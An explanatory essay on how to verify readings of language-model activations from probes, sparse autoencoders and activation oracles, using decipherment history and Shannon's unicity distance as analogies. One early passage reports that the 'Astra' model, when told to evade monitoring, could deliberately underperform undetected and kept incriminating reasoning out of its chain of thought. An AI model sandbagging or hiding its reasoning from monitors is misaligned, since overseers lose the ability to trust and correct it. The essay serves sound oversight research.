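# How to check that a reading of an AI model's internal states is correct

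## What it means to read a model's internal states

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Between its input and output, it computes long lists of numbers. These numbers result from training on enormous quantities of text, and no programmer chose them or gave them meanings. Researchers have spent about a decade building methods that turn the numbers into labels, and the newest methods produce fluent English descriptions of what a model is representing or working out. Such a description can be plausible but wrong, because its content may come from the method instead of the model.

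### From text to activations

Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. The program that runs the model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token's position, a layer computes a correction from the list there and information from earlier positions, then adds it to the list. If *h*₁₁ is the list after layer 11, then *h*₁₂ = *h*₁₁ + (the correction from layer 12). After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

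An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. In a large model the list has thousands of entries, and a single entry seldom means anything by itself. The list is a vector, so researchers can subtract one activation from another and look for directions that correspond to a topic, a language or a quantity.

A model can perform only a limited number of sequential computing steps in one pass through its layers. The usual remedy is for the model to write an intermediate result as text, which becomes input for the next step. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working of a hard maths problem. The resulting text, called the chain of thought, makes models far more capable and gives overseers something to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers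 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, recommended further research into monitoring chains of thought for intent to misbehave, while acknowledging that some misbehaviour would go undetected.

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a model carries out in its activations and never writes out as text. The medium of this reasoning is informally called "neuralese". Suppose a model is given the text "(3 + 4) × 5 =" and immediately answers 35. It might compute the sum in an early layer, pass it on in the activation, and multiply it by five in a later layer. The activation would then represent the 7 as something like (0.8, −1.3, 0.2, …), and neither the digit nor the word would appear in the text. The model might instead add 15 and 20, or simply reproduce the answer if the problem appeared often enough in its training data.

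All language models do a little of this, and developers can design them to do more. In one approach, the model feeds an activation back in where a written token would normally go, so it can run a long chain of steps without producing text. Another approach, called "recurrent depth" or "looped transformer", sends the same token through the same layers several times. This second approach is the milder change. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that the repeated computation stays at one token's position, and that a looped model passes no more hidden state from token to token than an ordinary transformer does.

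### The Astra report

Looping became a public controversy in the first days of September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which relied on an anonymous source, reported on the design of a model that OpenAI was about to release. According to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, OpenAI had used looping in part of the model, which saves computing power but keeps some of the reasoning out of natural language. Several of the safety researchers in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

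Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on social media that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model. Hashim reasonably infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, since GPT-4 could do little in one step and Astra is at most twice as deep. Pachocki did not deny the looping, and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible, which nearly confirms it.

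Opaque serial depth is the length of a system's longest chain of computing steps that doesn't pass through anything a person can read, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, it grows with the number of layers. In a looped transformer, it is the depth of one loop times the number of loops, and in a model that feeds activations back in place of text, it grows with every hidden step.

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the measure in 2026, and the nonprofit Redwood Research later adapted it to compare AI systems. By Redwood's version, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps, while even fairly small hypothetical designs with full latent reasoning would go far beyond that. Doubling a model's depth through looping would be a minor change compared with those designs, but it would equal years of normal scaling because depth has grown so slowly in ordinary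 models. Pachocki's post didn't define "depth", and OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's architecture when it released the model, so outsiders cannot calculate a depth from the ratio.

OpenAI has since disclosed more about the effect on monitoring than about the design. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, though OpenAI saw no evidence that it hid reasoning in innocent-looking text. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but not the architecture.

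Three days later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything. He did not list architecture as a cause. Redwood Research considers the cause of Astra's decline unclear, but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

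In November OpenAI moved some way towards that view, at least for models in general. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with "some architectural changes" and with lower perplexity, meaning that the model predicts text better before its later training. Astra's own design was still unconfirmed. On 5 December the blogger draganover, in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), called it "reportedly" a looped transformer and cited the original news story. Redwood Research, in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), had asked companies to publish externally verified figures for opaque serial depth. It suggested that interviews with employees, backed by a channel for whistleblowers, could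 verify the figures without revealing the design.

However much of the trend is due to architecture, it gives overseers a practical reason to examine more than the written text. OpenAI calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Pachocki wants to train monitors with direct access to a network's internals, and their reliability would depend on how accurately they read the activations.

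### The main decoders

A decoder is any method that turns activations into labels or text. The target model is the model under study, and a reading is the decoder's output for a particular activation.

The simplest decoder is a probe, which is a small classifier. To look for the 7 in the arithmetic example, a researcher would run the target model on many such problems, save the activations, label each one with the sum inside that problem's brackets, and train the probe to predict the label from the activation. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Each probe predicts only the property that its training data was labeled for.

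The logit lens needs no new training because it uses the model's own final step, which converts an activation into token probabilities. It applies that step to an activation from a middle layer and produces a list of likely next tokens. If "7" or "seven" appeared near the top of the list halfway through the arithmetic problem, that would suggest an intermediate sum. The method works best where the middle layers use the same format as the last one, and it can return only tokens from the vocabulary.

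A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of a few features, drawn from a large set in which each feature has its own direction: *h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where almost every weight *f* is zero. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and penalises the use of many features at once. The SAE learns these features from the activations, without names. A person or another language model then examines the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a label, such as "the number seven", which is an interpretation of the feature.

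Verbalizers are language models that take an activation as input and describe it or answer questions about it in words. Researchers at Anthropic built a kind that they call activation oracles. An oracle typically starts as a copy of the target model, the model whose activations it will read. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question in ordinary English, and the researchers add the target's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholder positions. They trained the oracles on questions about the instructions a target model had received, on yes-or-no classification, and on predicting the text before or after the point where an activation came from. In one trial, the target had been trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and the researchers could ask the oracle directly what the word was. However, an oracle answers only the questions people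 think to ask, and each answer takes more computation than producing the activation did.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a verbalizer trained with a second model, which must reconstruct the activation from the verbalizer's description alone. This training needs no labelled answers, but it may distort the language of the descriptions. When Redwood Research defines which text counts as readable for its depth measure, it excludes descriptions from an NLA that has been strongly optimised to encode activations, because the tokens can come to stand in for another kind of data.

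### Present, used, meant

Suppose a decoder receives the activation at the equals sign in "(3 + 4) × 5 =" and returns "the intermediate result is 7". A researcher who reports this output might be claiming any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that across many such problems, some rule recovers the sum from the activation more often than chance. This can be true even if the model has not computed the sum, because a decoder that can add can recover 7 from an activation that holds the 3 and the 4 separately.

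A stronger claim is that the model uses the 7, meaning that later layers take it as an input to the multiplication. Evidence for this has to come from the model's behavior. If a researcher changes the pattern for 7 into the pattern for 9 and the answer becomes 45, the later layers depend on that pattern. If the answer stays at 35, the 7 may be a by-product, and the model may have added 15 and 20 instead.

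A further claim is that the pattern means seven, that is, that it plays the same role in the model's computation as the word "seven" plays in English. Showing that the model uses the pattern does not establish this. The same pattern might also appear when the model reads telephone numbers and "Boeing 747", but not when it reads a sentence about the number of days in a week. In that case, the pattern would represent the written digit rather than the quantity. The label "7" fits both, and we cannot tell which is right from the arithmetic problem alone.

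People easily mistake the first assertion for the third, partly because a reading stated in English already sounds like the third. "The model is thinking of seven" is a natural way to report a result that may show only that a classifier scored well.

A reading can be projected, meaning that its content comes from the decoder or its user and not from the activation. In an example from Anthropic, a target model may have represented several facts about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An activation oracle trained to guess demographics can combine them itself and answer "Irish". Anthropic's researchers add that in the worst case an oracle might confabulate, producing a claim that is specific and fluent but false.

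The Irish case is the harder of the two because the user may really be Irish. The user's passport would then confirm the answer, but the answer would still be a false account of what the target model had computed. People can project too. Anyone who learned at school to work out the brackets first will expect a 7 in the arithmetic example and will be inclined to accept a reading that contains one, even if the model computed the answer another way.

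Anthropic regards light methods such as linear probes and SAEs as less prone to this, because they have little capacity to infer anything the activation does not already contain. This reasoning applies to the extraction step but not to the label a person later gives an SAE feature. A simple decoder can also express very little.

### What a decipherment establishes

Deciphering a lost script means learning to read it again after everyone who could read it has died. Scholars have to do several separate things to get there, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

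People deciphering a script begin by working out which marks are variants of one sign, how many signs there are, and which way the writing runs. For Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, the American scholar Emmett Bennett had worked out a standard list of signs before anyone could pronounce them. The next step is to match each sign to its sound, which Michael Ventris did for Linear B in 1952. Understanding the language is a further step, which followed quickly for Linear B because the sounds turned out to spell an early form of Greek.

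Etruscan, a language of ancient Italy, shows how much the last two can differ. The Etruscans adapted their alphabet from the Greek one, so scholars can read almost any Etruscan inscription aloud. They understand the short, formulaic ones, mostly epitaphs and dedications, but much of the rest remains obscure because Etruscan has no well-understood relative. The most helpful evidence in such a situation is a bilingual, an inscription with the same text in a known and an unknown script or language. A famous example is the Rosetta Stone, which has a decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts.

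Activation research has rough counterparts to these stages. An SAE without labels is something like a list of signs, since it separates recurring units without assigning them meanings. The logit lens is closer to sounding, since it yields words without showing what they do in the computation. A verbalizer's sentence looks like a finished translation, but a reader cannot tell from it whether anyone completed the earlier stages.

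Reading a model's activations is harder than deciphering an inscription in one way and easier in another. A scribe wrote in a human language for other people to read, so a decipherer can assume that a translation exists. An activation is used only by the layers after it, so it may not have one. But a decipherer has a fixed and often small set of inscriptions, while a researcher can run the model on as many new texts as needed and rerun it with an activation altered partway through.

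## Why a wrong reading can fit all the evidence

In 1655 the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher finished publishing *Egyptian Oedipus*, the product of more than twenty years' work on hieroglyphs. He had gathered almost every hieroglyphic inscription then known in Europe and translated them, sign by sign, into Latin. His translations were learned, but they were wrong. His method gave him so much freedom that he could have found a meaning in almost any row of signs, so finding one was no evidence that his reading was correct.

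### Kircher's obelisks

The obelisk in the garden of the Villa Celimontana in Rome comes from Heliopolis, where Ramesses II put it up in the thirteenth century BC. Its inscription gives the king's names and titles, which take about twenty words in English. Stolzenberg (2013), in *Athanasius Kircher and the Hieroglyphic Sphinx*, prints this translation beside Kircher's, which runs to more than 200 words. Kircher's version describes the god Osiris flowing down through a series of worlds, attended by a "polymorphous Spirit", and gives instructions about a sacred table that protects against hostile powers.

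Kircher had decided in advance that hieroglyphs encoded a wisdom going back to Adam, and he scoffed at the idea that an obelisk might bear something as mundane as a king's name. Since he also believed that Greek hymns, the Kabbalah, Arabic magic and alchemy all preserved pieces of this wisdom, he could take the meaning of a sign from any of them. His critics were in a poor position to correct him because, as Stolzenberg points out, most scholars of the time doubted his key to the hieroglyphs but agreed that the signs were symbols of sacred mysteries.

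Kircher even made a successful prediction. The obelisk now in Piazza Navona was incomplete when he began work on it, and he filled the gaps with the signs he thought belonged there. By his own account, the missing pieces later turned up and bore exactly those signs. But he had noticed that the obelisk repeats the same inscriptions on different sides, so he could restore a gap by copying. He still had no idea what the text meant, which, according to the Getty, the Los Angeles museum and research institute, celebrates the Roman emperor Domitian and his dynasty.

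### The Phaistos Disc

People who try to read the Phaistos Disc have almost no text to work from, whereas Kircher had plenty. The Italian archaeologist Luigi Pernier found this clay disc, about 16 centimetres across, on Crete in 1908. Someone had stamped a spiral of signs into each side, 241 in total, using 45 different ones. No other text in quite the same script has turned up.

Many solutions to the Phaistos Disc have been proposed. Duhoux (2000), in *How Not to Decipher the Phaistos Disc*, lists Basque, Chinese, Dravidian, Greek, Hittite, Luwian, Semitic, Slavic and Sumerian among the suggested languages, and adds that if one decipherment is correct, all the others are wrong. In 1911 George Hempl read the disc as Greek and found a prophetess named Xipho dedicating spoils. Jean Faucounau also read it as Greek, in a very early dialect, and found a funeral hymn to a man named Arion. In 2004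 a Dutch group read it as a letter to Nestor about land ownership, written in Luwian, a language of ancient Anatolia. Each got connected sentences from the same 241 signs. Faucounau counted about thirty proofs of his solution and thought most of them were decisive on their own.

Duhoux can reject many of these without judging whether the translation makes sense. The stamping runs from the rim to the centre, so a reading that runs outwards is wrong. There are too few different signs for a script of whole-word signs, but the number suits a syllabary, in which most signs stand for syllables. The words seem to vary more at the beginning than at the end, with 15 apparent prefixes and 8 suffixes. Linear A, the undeciphered script of Minoan Crete, has a similar balance (17 to 12 in a text of the same length), whereas Greek texts in Linear B have many more suffixes than prefixes. That counts against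 Greek, though it doesn't identify the language.

Elizabeth Barber, who wrote a handbook on decipherment in 1974, thought the disc was too short for anyone to prove a solution statistically or to disprove one. Palaima (2017), in *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G.F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis, Decipherment*, takes this to mean that every proposed decipherment fails the standard of probability.

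Researchers are still trying to decipher ancient scripts. *3,800-Year-Old Phaistos Disk’s Script May Have Been Designed to Conceal Sacred Texts* (Altuntaş, 2026) reports that Brent Davis of the University of Melbourne has assigned trial sound values to all 45 signs on the disc and finds that the result could closely resemble the language of Linear A. Davis stresses that this is an experiment and that the disc remains undeciphered, according to Ancient Origins' *Was the Phaistos Disk Written in a Secret Script to Hide Sacred Texts?* (2026). The same week, National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) described a dispute among researchers over a preprint that claimed to have decoded the language of the Indus civilisation, and over what AI can contribute to such work.

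### How much text rules out the wrong answers

An enciphered text can be too short to have only one solution. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out roughly how long the text must be for only one solution to remain. He called this length the unicity distance.

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. The key is the table of replacements. There are 26! (26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1) possible tables, and if all are equally likely, the codebreaker's uncertainty about the key is H(K) = log₂(26!), or about 88 bits.

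The regularity of English helps the codebreaker reduce this uncertainty. A letter picked at random from 26 carries log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits of information, but a letter in meaningful English carries only about 1.5, because the surrounding letters make it partly predictable. The difference is the redundancy, D = 3.2 bits per letter. So the fraction of all N-letter strings that would pass for English is only about 2^(−DN).

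Now imagine trying every key on a message of N letters. The right key gives the message. Treat every wrong key as giving a random string, which passes for English with probability 2^(−DN). There are 2^H(K) keys, so the expected number of false solutions is about

2^H(K) × 2^(−DN) = 2^(H(K) − DN).

This number falls to one when DN equals H(K), so the unicity distance is U = H(K)/D. For English, this is 88/3.2, or about 28 letters.

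The change around 28 letters is abrupt. With 20 letters, by the formula, there are about 22 million wrong keys that give passable English, although many of them differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain and so produce the same reading. With 40 letters, the expected number of wrong keys is about one in 800 billion. Shannon reported that in practice 30 letters nearly always have a single solution, while with 20 it is usually easy to find several. His own theoretical figure was 27 letters, which is close to 28 partly by luck. He put the redundancy of English lower, at about 2.3 bits a letter, which alone would give 38 letters, and then corrected for the fact that a short message doesn't use the whole alphabet.

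Shannon also used the formula to judge whether an analyst had "read a solution into" a text, a question that bears directly on Kircher. He cited the supposed ciphers in Shakespeare and the "Roger Bacon" manuscript, now better known as the Voynich manuscript, as cases where cryptographers suspected this. His rule was to trust a solution that works for much more text than the unicity distance and to be highly suspicious of one that rests on about that much or less.

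For a syllabary the numbers are larger. Suppose a script has 87 signs, about as many as Linear B, and each stands for one syllable of a known language. There are 87! ways to match signs to syllables, so H(K) is about 440 bits. A random sign carries log₂ 87 = 6.44 bits. If we assume that half of that is redundant, D is 3.22 bits per sign and U is about 137 signs.

That figure holds only if each sign has exactly one reading. In many scripts a sign can have several, because the script leaves out sounds or uses one sign for several similar syllables. Suppose a decipherer may read each sign in *m* ways, choosing freely each time. A single key then yields *m*^N candidate readings of an N-sign text, and the same derivation gives U = H(K)/(D − log₂ *m*). The text needed rises from 137 signs to about 200 with two readings per sign, and to about 360 with four. With ten, log₂ *m* exceeds the redundancy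 D, so no amount of text would be enough to identify the correct reading. Shannon described a milder version of this effect, in which deleting the vowels from an English message before enciphering it increases the unicity distance three- or fourfold.

Real spelling rules usually depend on the neighbouring sounds, so they leave the reader less freedom than a free choice at every sign would. In the 1960s Douglas Young called the spelling rules for Linear B a parlour game, but the scholars working on the script had more than 2,400 inscriptions.

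The disc has 241 signs. Barber assumed a syllabary of 100 signs and got a unicity distance of 225, which is close to the length of the whole text. Duhoux thinks the syllabary was smaller. A standard formula, which estimates the full set of signs from the length of a sample and the number of different signs in it, gives about 55 for the disc. The formula gave five too few for a Cypriot tablet of similar length, whose syllabary has 56 signs, so he settles on about 60 for the disc. Barber's figure implies a redundancy of about 2.3 bits per sign. If that also holds for 60 signs, the unicity distance drops to about 117, and the disc would be long enough in principle. But if the decipherer can choose between two readings for each sign, the unicity distance rises to about 204. With three readings it is 364, which is more signs than the disc has. Faucounau, who was sure he had the solution, estimated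 the syllabary at 88 or 95 signs, and Duhoux notes that a decipherment would be difficult if not impossible with a syllabary of that size.

### Where the formula stops applying

Shannon assumed that the codebreaker knows the type of cipher and the language of the message. For a lost script, both may be unknown. If the language is one of a thousand well-documented ones, having to choose among them adds only 10 bits to the key, which three or four more signs of text would offset. But if nobody knows the language, a decipherer who tried the right key would not recognise the result as sensible, so the redundancy, however large, would eliminate no keys. Shannon acknowledged this limit with the example of an intercepted message between Martian invaders, for which any prior probabilities would be close to meaningless.

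Decipherers can also cause this problem themselves. Faucounau partly reconstructed his own dialect of Greek, with sound changes that suited his reading. Each adjustment like this enlarges the set of strings that count as sensible, which lowers D. Kircher was an extreme case. He accepted any sentence in the right mystical register and let a sign stand for ideas from half a dozen traditions, so having nearly every inscription in Europe didn't help him.

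Treating wrong keys as producing random strings is also an idealisation. A key with one wrong value produces text that is mostly right, so errors in rare signs can remain long after the solution as a whole is secure. Nine of the disc's signs occur only once, and the text provides almost no check on the values assigned to them. Even when there is only one solution, people may not be able to find it. Shannon calculated that a machine testing one key every microsecond would need about three trillion years to solve a simple substitution by brute force.

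Other evidence, such as a bilingual text, a place name or a picture of what a tablet lists, can remove most of the uncertainty about the key before any counting starts. So U is a poor guide to the exact number of signs a real decipherment needs, but it is still a reason to ask how many choices the decipherer made and how much text was left over to check them.

In Davis's experiment, for example, matching 45 signs to 45 sound values involves about 186 bits of choice. A resemblance to Linear A is therefore strong evidence only if he chose the values for reasons unrelated to the resemblance.

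### Fitting labels to activations

A probe's weights are also something like a key. The researcher fits them to labelled activations, and only the labels constrain them. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover calculated how many labellings of a set of points this kind of classifier can fit.

For points on a line, a linear classifier sets a threshold and chooses which side counts as "yes". It can fit any labelling of two points, but not three points labelled yes, no, yes in order. In a plane, the classifier draws a straight line. It can fit any labelling of three points that aren't in a row, but not the four corners of a square when one opposite pair is labelled "yes" and the other "no". In general, a linear classifier with a bias (an adjustable threshold) in *d* dimensions can fit every labelling of *d* + 1 points, as long as the points are in general position, meaning that they don't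 all lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions.

The classifier computes *w*·*x* + *b*, where *x* is the activation, *w* is a list of *d* weights and *b* is the bias. We can write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and require *w*·*x* + *b* to equal the label for each of the *d* + 1 points. This gives *d* + 1 equations in *d* + 1 unknowns (the weights and the bias), which have a solution for any set of labels because the points are in general position.

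Activations often have 4,096 entries, and a probe on them can fit all 2^4,097 possible labellings of 4,097 examples. A researcher could collect activations from 4,000 texts, label each one "honest" or "deceptive" by coin toss, and train a probe that gets every label right. This becomes less likely as examples are added. By Cover's count, a linear classifier can fit exactly half of all labellings at 8,194 examples, twice the number of adjustable values. At 10,000 examples, the chance of fitting a coin-toss labelling perfectly is below one in 10^70. Real activations often lie close to a space of fewer dimensions, in which case it takes fewer examples to make a perfect fit to random labels unlikely.

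The standard remedy is to test the probe on examples it was not trained on, where a probe fitted to coin tosses should get about half right. Researchers can also measure the problem with control tasks, in which they train a probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it can learn when the labels don't depend on the property of interest.

New examples from the same source can't separate two properties that always occur together. For example, a probe might be trained to detect the intermediate sum in problems like "(3 + 4) × 5 =". If every problem multiplies by five, a sum of 7 always comes with an answer of 35. The probe could be detecting the model's early estimate of the answer and still identify the sum perfectly, even on new problems of the same kind. Varying the multiplier would separate the sum from the answer, but the researcher has to think of this alternative explanation first, and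 for a property like deception there are many.

Labels for SAE features have the same weakness. Suppose there are a million plausible short labels. Even if each example text eliminated half of the wrong labels, it would take about 20 texts to get down to one. The texts on which a feature is most active tend to resemble one another, so each one eliminates far fewer than half. For example, the labels "aviation", "large manufacturers" and "product numbers" all fit a set of passages about Boeing aircraft roughly equally well.

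### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Labels are easy to get wrong, but some researchers go further and try to recover the algorithm that a network runs, testing their explanations by dismantling or altering the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether such tests rule out all but one explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data can single out one value for it.

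They worked with networks small enough to enumerate the candidates. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It computes XOR, which means the output should be 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. If the four possible inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, opposite corners have the same output. A linear classifier can't separate them, so the network has to compute intermediate values. It can do this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" or "second but not first".

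To find out which one a network uses, researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers after they remove everything else, and then work out which logical operation each unit in it performs. The team found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. These had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

A single unit can have more than one interpretation. For example, a unit's activation might be 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes OR if any activation above 0.2 counts as "on", but AND if only activations above 0.6 count. Nothing in the unit itself makes either threshold the right one, and the choice changes what the next layer appears to do with the unit's output.

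The other common approach starts with an algorithm and searches for units that correspond to its steps. This test is stricter because it includes interventions. If a researcher changes the supposed intermediate value in the network, the output has to change as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network and found perfect-scoring ways to match both to its units, 159 in total. These matches were fairly simple, and later theoretical work found that if the matching can be arbitrarily non-linear, passing this kind of test means very little.

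Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the improvement levelled off after four operations. The team also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

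These numbers don't transfer directly to language models. Apart from added random noise, XOR has only four inputs, so the network's behaviour, like a very short text in the earlier calculation, offers little to test an explanation against. A language model does much more, and the result for several operations suggests that this should help. But it is also much larger, and researchers usually try to explain one narrow behaviour at a time. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues reasonably put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale.

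Some of the competing explanations may also be correct at the same time. If two different circuits can each compute XOR unaided, the network may contain both. The study counts two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so correct explanations of a redundant network could be counted as incompatible. Redundancy doesn't explain why the same unit is OR at one threshold and AND at another, though. Choosing the simplest explanation never narrowed the candidates to one in these experiments.

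One reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Several explanations can coexist if each predicts what the network will do and lets people control it, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that even translation between human languages is underdetermined in a similar way. Méloux and colleagues take this position on explanations seriously and suggest that researchers state which practical goal an explanation should serve.

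The reply is good for some goals. An engineer who wants to stop a model from producing a certain kind of output can use any explanation that reliably leads to a working fix. But two explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs someone has tried, whereas the two formulations of mechanics agree about every possible experiment. An overseer who wants to know whether a model is planning to deceive its users cares most about situations that haven't come up yet. In those situations, one explanation may predict honest behaviour and another dishonest behaviour, even though both have passed every test so far.

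## Controls in which there is nothing to read

In a null control, researchers run a method on material that has nothing in it to read, to see how easily it produces readings anyway. If the results look as good as the readings from the real material, those readings were no evidence that the real material contained anything.

The researcher first chooses material that closely resembles the real material but cannot contain the content, then runs the whole method on it unchanged, including any searching. Someone who tried twelve layers of a model and reported the best one has to try twelve layers on this material too, and keep the best. The researcher then scores the result with the same measure as before, and repeats the run many times because a single score could be high or low by luck.

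Suppose a probe for deceptive text gets 71% of new examples right. To make null material, the researcher shuffles the labels "honest" and "deceptive" among the texts, so that they no longer have anything to do with the activations, and trains and tests a new probe. After 19 shuffles, one null probe has scored 73% and the other 18 have scored below 71%. The permutation p-value is

p = (1 + null scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + null runs) = (1 + 1) / (1 + 19) = 0.10.

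The added ones count the real run as a member of the group. If the real labels were as arbitrary as the shuffled ones, the real score would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it would come in the top two 10% of the time. The lowest possible p-value is 1/20 with 19 shuffled runs and 1/100 with 99. The p-value is not the probability that the reading is false. It also doesn't measure how good the probe is, since a probe that gets 52% right can beat every shuffled run if there are enough examples.

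### Newbold and the Voynich manuscript

John Manly, a scholar of English at the University of Chicago, refuted a famous decipherment largely with null controls that the decipherer had unknowingly run himself. In April 1921 William Newbold, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, announced that he had solved the Voynich manuscript, an illustrated book in a script found nowhere else. He claimed that the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon had secretly recorded in it what he saw through a compound microscope, including sperm and egg cells, centuries before the instrument's known invention. Newbold died before he could finish, and his friend Roland Kent published the work in 1928. Manly replied in *Roger Bacon and the Voynich MS* (*Speculum*, 1931).

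Newbold got most of his messages from Latin texts on alchemy and similar subjects, in which he thought Bacon had hidden them. Each overlapping pair of letters in the Latin stood for one letter of the message, so *oritur* gives the pairs *or*, *ri*, *it*, *tu* and *ur*. But many pairs could stand for several letters (*af* could stand for ten), and the decipherer could then rearrange the letters, in stretches of 55 or 110, until they made sense. To show how much freedom this allows, Manly cited a writer who had made 3,100 prose anagrams from the 31 letters of one line of the Hail Mary. William Friedman, an army cryptographer, spent about fifteen minutes on one of Newbold's letter sequences and got "Paris is lured into loving vestals".

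For the manuscript itself, Newbold also looked through a magnifying glass or microscope for tiny shorthand signs inside each pen stroke. Manly and several experts in old handwriting thought the signs were cracks in the dried ink. Newbold himself wrote that he often couldn't read the same text twice in exactly the same way.

Manly's strongest evidence was the list of texts in which Newbold had found messages. One was a gunpowder recipe containing a string of odd letters, which Newbold deciphered to his satisfaction. No surviving manuscript has those letters, which seem to come from a misreading of some distorted Greek letters in the edition of 1542, about 250 years after Bacon died. Newbold also found nearly 500 letters of a message he attributed to Bacon in a passage that names another friar as its author. In a third text, from the Vatican, he had copied more than 400 of the 1,955 letters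 wrongly or doubtfully, and he still found a message. When Manly sent him corrections, Newbold tried them on one passage and reported that the letters "readily recompose into a much better text".

Newbold knew that his system was loose. He defended it by saying that the messages contained facts he hadn't known, and two professors did produce copper by following one of the recipes. Manly replied that a man as widely read as Newbold could have supplied the recipe himself without realising it. He also pointed out that Newbold read the date of an eclipse in the manuscript only after an astronomer had given him one. As with the Irish user, a statement can be true without having come from the supposed source. Manly's evidence refutes Newbold's method but doesn't settle what the manuscript means.

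### Ciphers in Shakespeare

Friedman had learned cryptography among people who made a similar mistake. *How to Make Anything Signify Anything* (Sherman, 2010) recounts that Friedman and his future wife Elizebeth worked at Riverbank, a private laboratory near Chicago, where Elizabeth Gallup was searching Shakespeare's plays for messages from the Elizabethan philosopher Francis Bacon. Gallup sorted the printed letters into two slightly different typefaces and read each group of five as one letter of the message. The original printing was haphazard, so the sorting left plenty of room for judgement. Friedman helped draw charts for the project before he lost faith in it.

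The Friedmans, who later became two of the leading American codebreakers, published *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* in 1957. According to the summary in *A Demonstrably Valid Cipher*, they required a solution to be grammatical and to mean something in the language its author supposedly used, though it didn't have to be true. The key could be complicated, but it had to be unambiguous, so that two people working separately could apply its rules without discretion and get the same message. Newbold's method fails this requirement at almost every letter.

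The Friedmans also used false messages as controls, checking whether a method would find a message that could not be there. The economist Wallace Cunningham had extracted hidden stories from Shakespeare's plays. Time's *Scrambled Ciphers & Bacon* reports that Friedman applied Cunningham's code to a page of *Julius Caesar* and got a message saying that Theodore Roosevelt had written the play and Bacon had stolen it from him. An earlier enthusiast, the politician Ignatius Donnelly, had found messages denying that Shakespeare wrote the plays. The article adds that another scholar promptly used Donnelly's methods to produce a message saying that Shakespeare did write them.

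Other Baconians added up letters, with A as 1, B as 2 and so on. In the 24-letter alphabet of the time, "Francis" comes to 67 and "Bacon" to 33, which makes 100. The Friedmans observed that "Wm. Friedman" also makes 100, with 33 for "Wm." and 67 for "Friedman".

R. L. Winnick ran a cleaner control on his own, more recent claim about Shakespeare. In 2009 he argued that the *Sonnets* conceal the name of Henry Wriothesley, Earl of Southampton. Three of the more than 2,100 lines contain every letter of "Wriothesley" twice over. Winnick counted such lines in sonnets by other poets and found them about equally common. He kept the claim anyway, arguing that the letters in Shakespeare's three lines are bunched closely together and that those lines are especially significant. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, calls these arguments rationalisations, because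 one can almost always find some special feature afterwards. If Winnick wanted to add conditions, he needed to apply them to the other poets' lines as well.

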